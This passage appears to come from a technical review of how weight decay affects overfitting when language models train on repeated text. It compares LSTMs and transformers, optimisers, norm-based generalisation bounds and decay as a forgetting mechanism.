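The amount of text per weight clearly matters too. The best $\lambda$ rose with model size in the runs on 200 million tokens, and it rose as text became scarcer in the scaling-law runs. But this trend doesn't explain the LSTM results. The AWD-LSTM has about 27 weights for every token of the Penn Treebank, compared with 7 in the largest model of Kim and colleagues, so a strong penalty should help it more. The trend might not hold when overfitting is that severe, but no experiment covers the range between these two ratios.

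The effect of the optimiser remains untested. The LSTMs were trained with plain stochastic gradient descent and the transformers with AdamW, and nobody seems to have trained the same model on repeated text with both. In D'Angelo and colleagues' single-pass runs, an ordinary ℓ2 penalty worked as well as decoupled decay, but those runs had almost no overfitting to reduce.

The effect of architecture is also untested. An ℓ2 penalty can shorten an LSTM's memory, whereas attention gives a transformer direct access to even distant earlier tokens, so a transformer plausibly tolerates strong decay better. A proper test would train both architectures on the same text with the same range of penalties. Decay had only a weak effect in the sweep by Jha and colleagues, which shows that using a transformer and AdamW is not enough by itself to make the effect strong.

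### Whether smaller norms are the reason

Nobody seems to have computed a norm-based generalisation bound for any of these runs. The closest evidence comes from Ni and colleagues, who tracked the ℓ2 norm of the weights. Removing weight decay increased the norm in every set-up, but it severely damaged only the next-token model trained on repeated text. Larger norms did no harm with fresh text, and almost none to the diffusion model even after 96 epochs.

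Norm bounds are consistent with part of this. With a billion unique tokens instead of 96 billion, a bound that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ is about ten times larger for the same weights, so a norm that is harmless in one pass could be a problem when the text repeats. The diffusion model is harder to explain with the norm alone, because its text repeated just as often. A bound would have to account for the random masking, which turns each text into many different examples.

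The size of the effect also fits the bounds for deep networks poorly. If the run is long enough to reach equilibrium and gradient noise dominates, raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 3.0 under AdamW divides the equilibrium norm of each weight matrix by about 5.5. The product of the norms of twelve matrices then falls by a factor of about 700 million. The overfitting coefficient $P$ also fell, but only by a factor of 29.

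Strong decay could also reduce overfitting by making old updates fade sooner, as it may in single-pass training. If decay removes 68% of a weight each epoch, an update from a passage shrinks by about two thirds before the passage is repeated, whereas at 1% per epoch, updates from dozens of repetitions can add up.

Kosson and colleagues' method could help separate the two explanations, because it keeps weight norms fixed while turning the weights as fast as weight decay does. If it also prevented overfitting on repeated text, small norms could not be the main reason strong decay works. If it failed, the case for a norm-based explanation would be much stronger.
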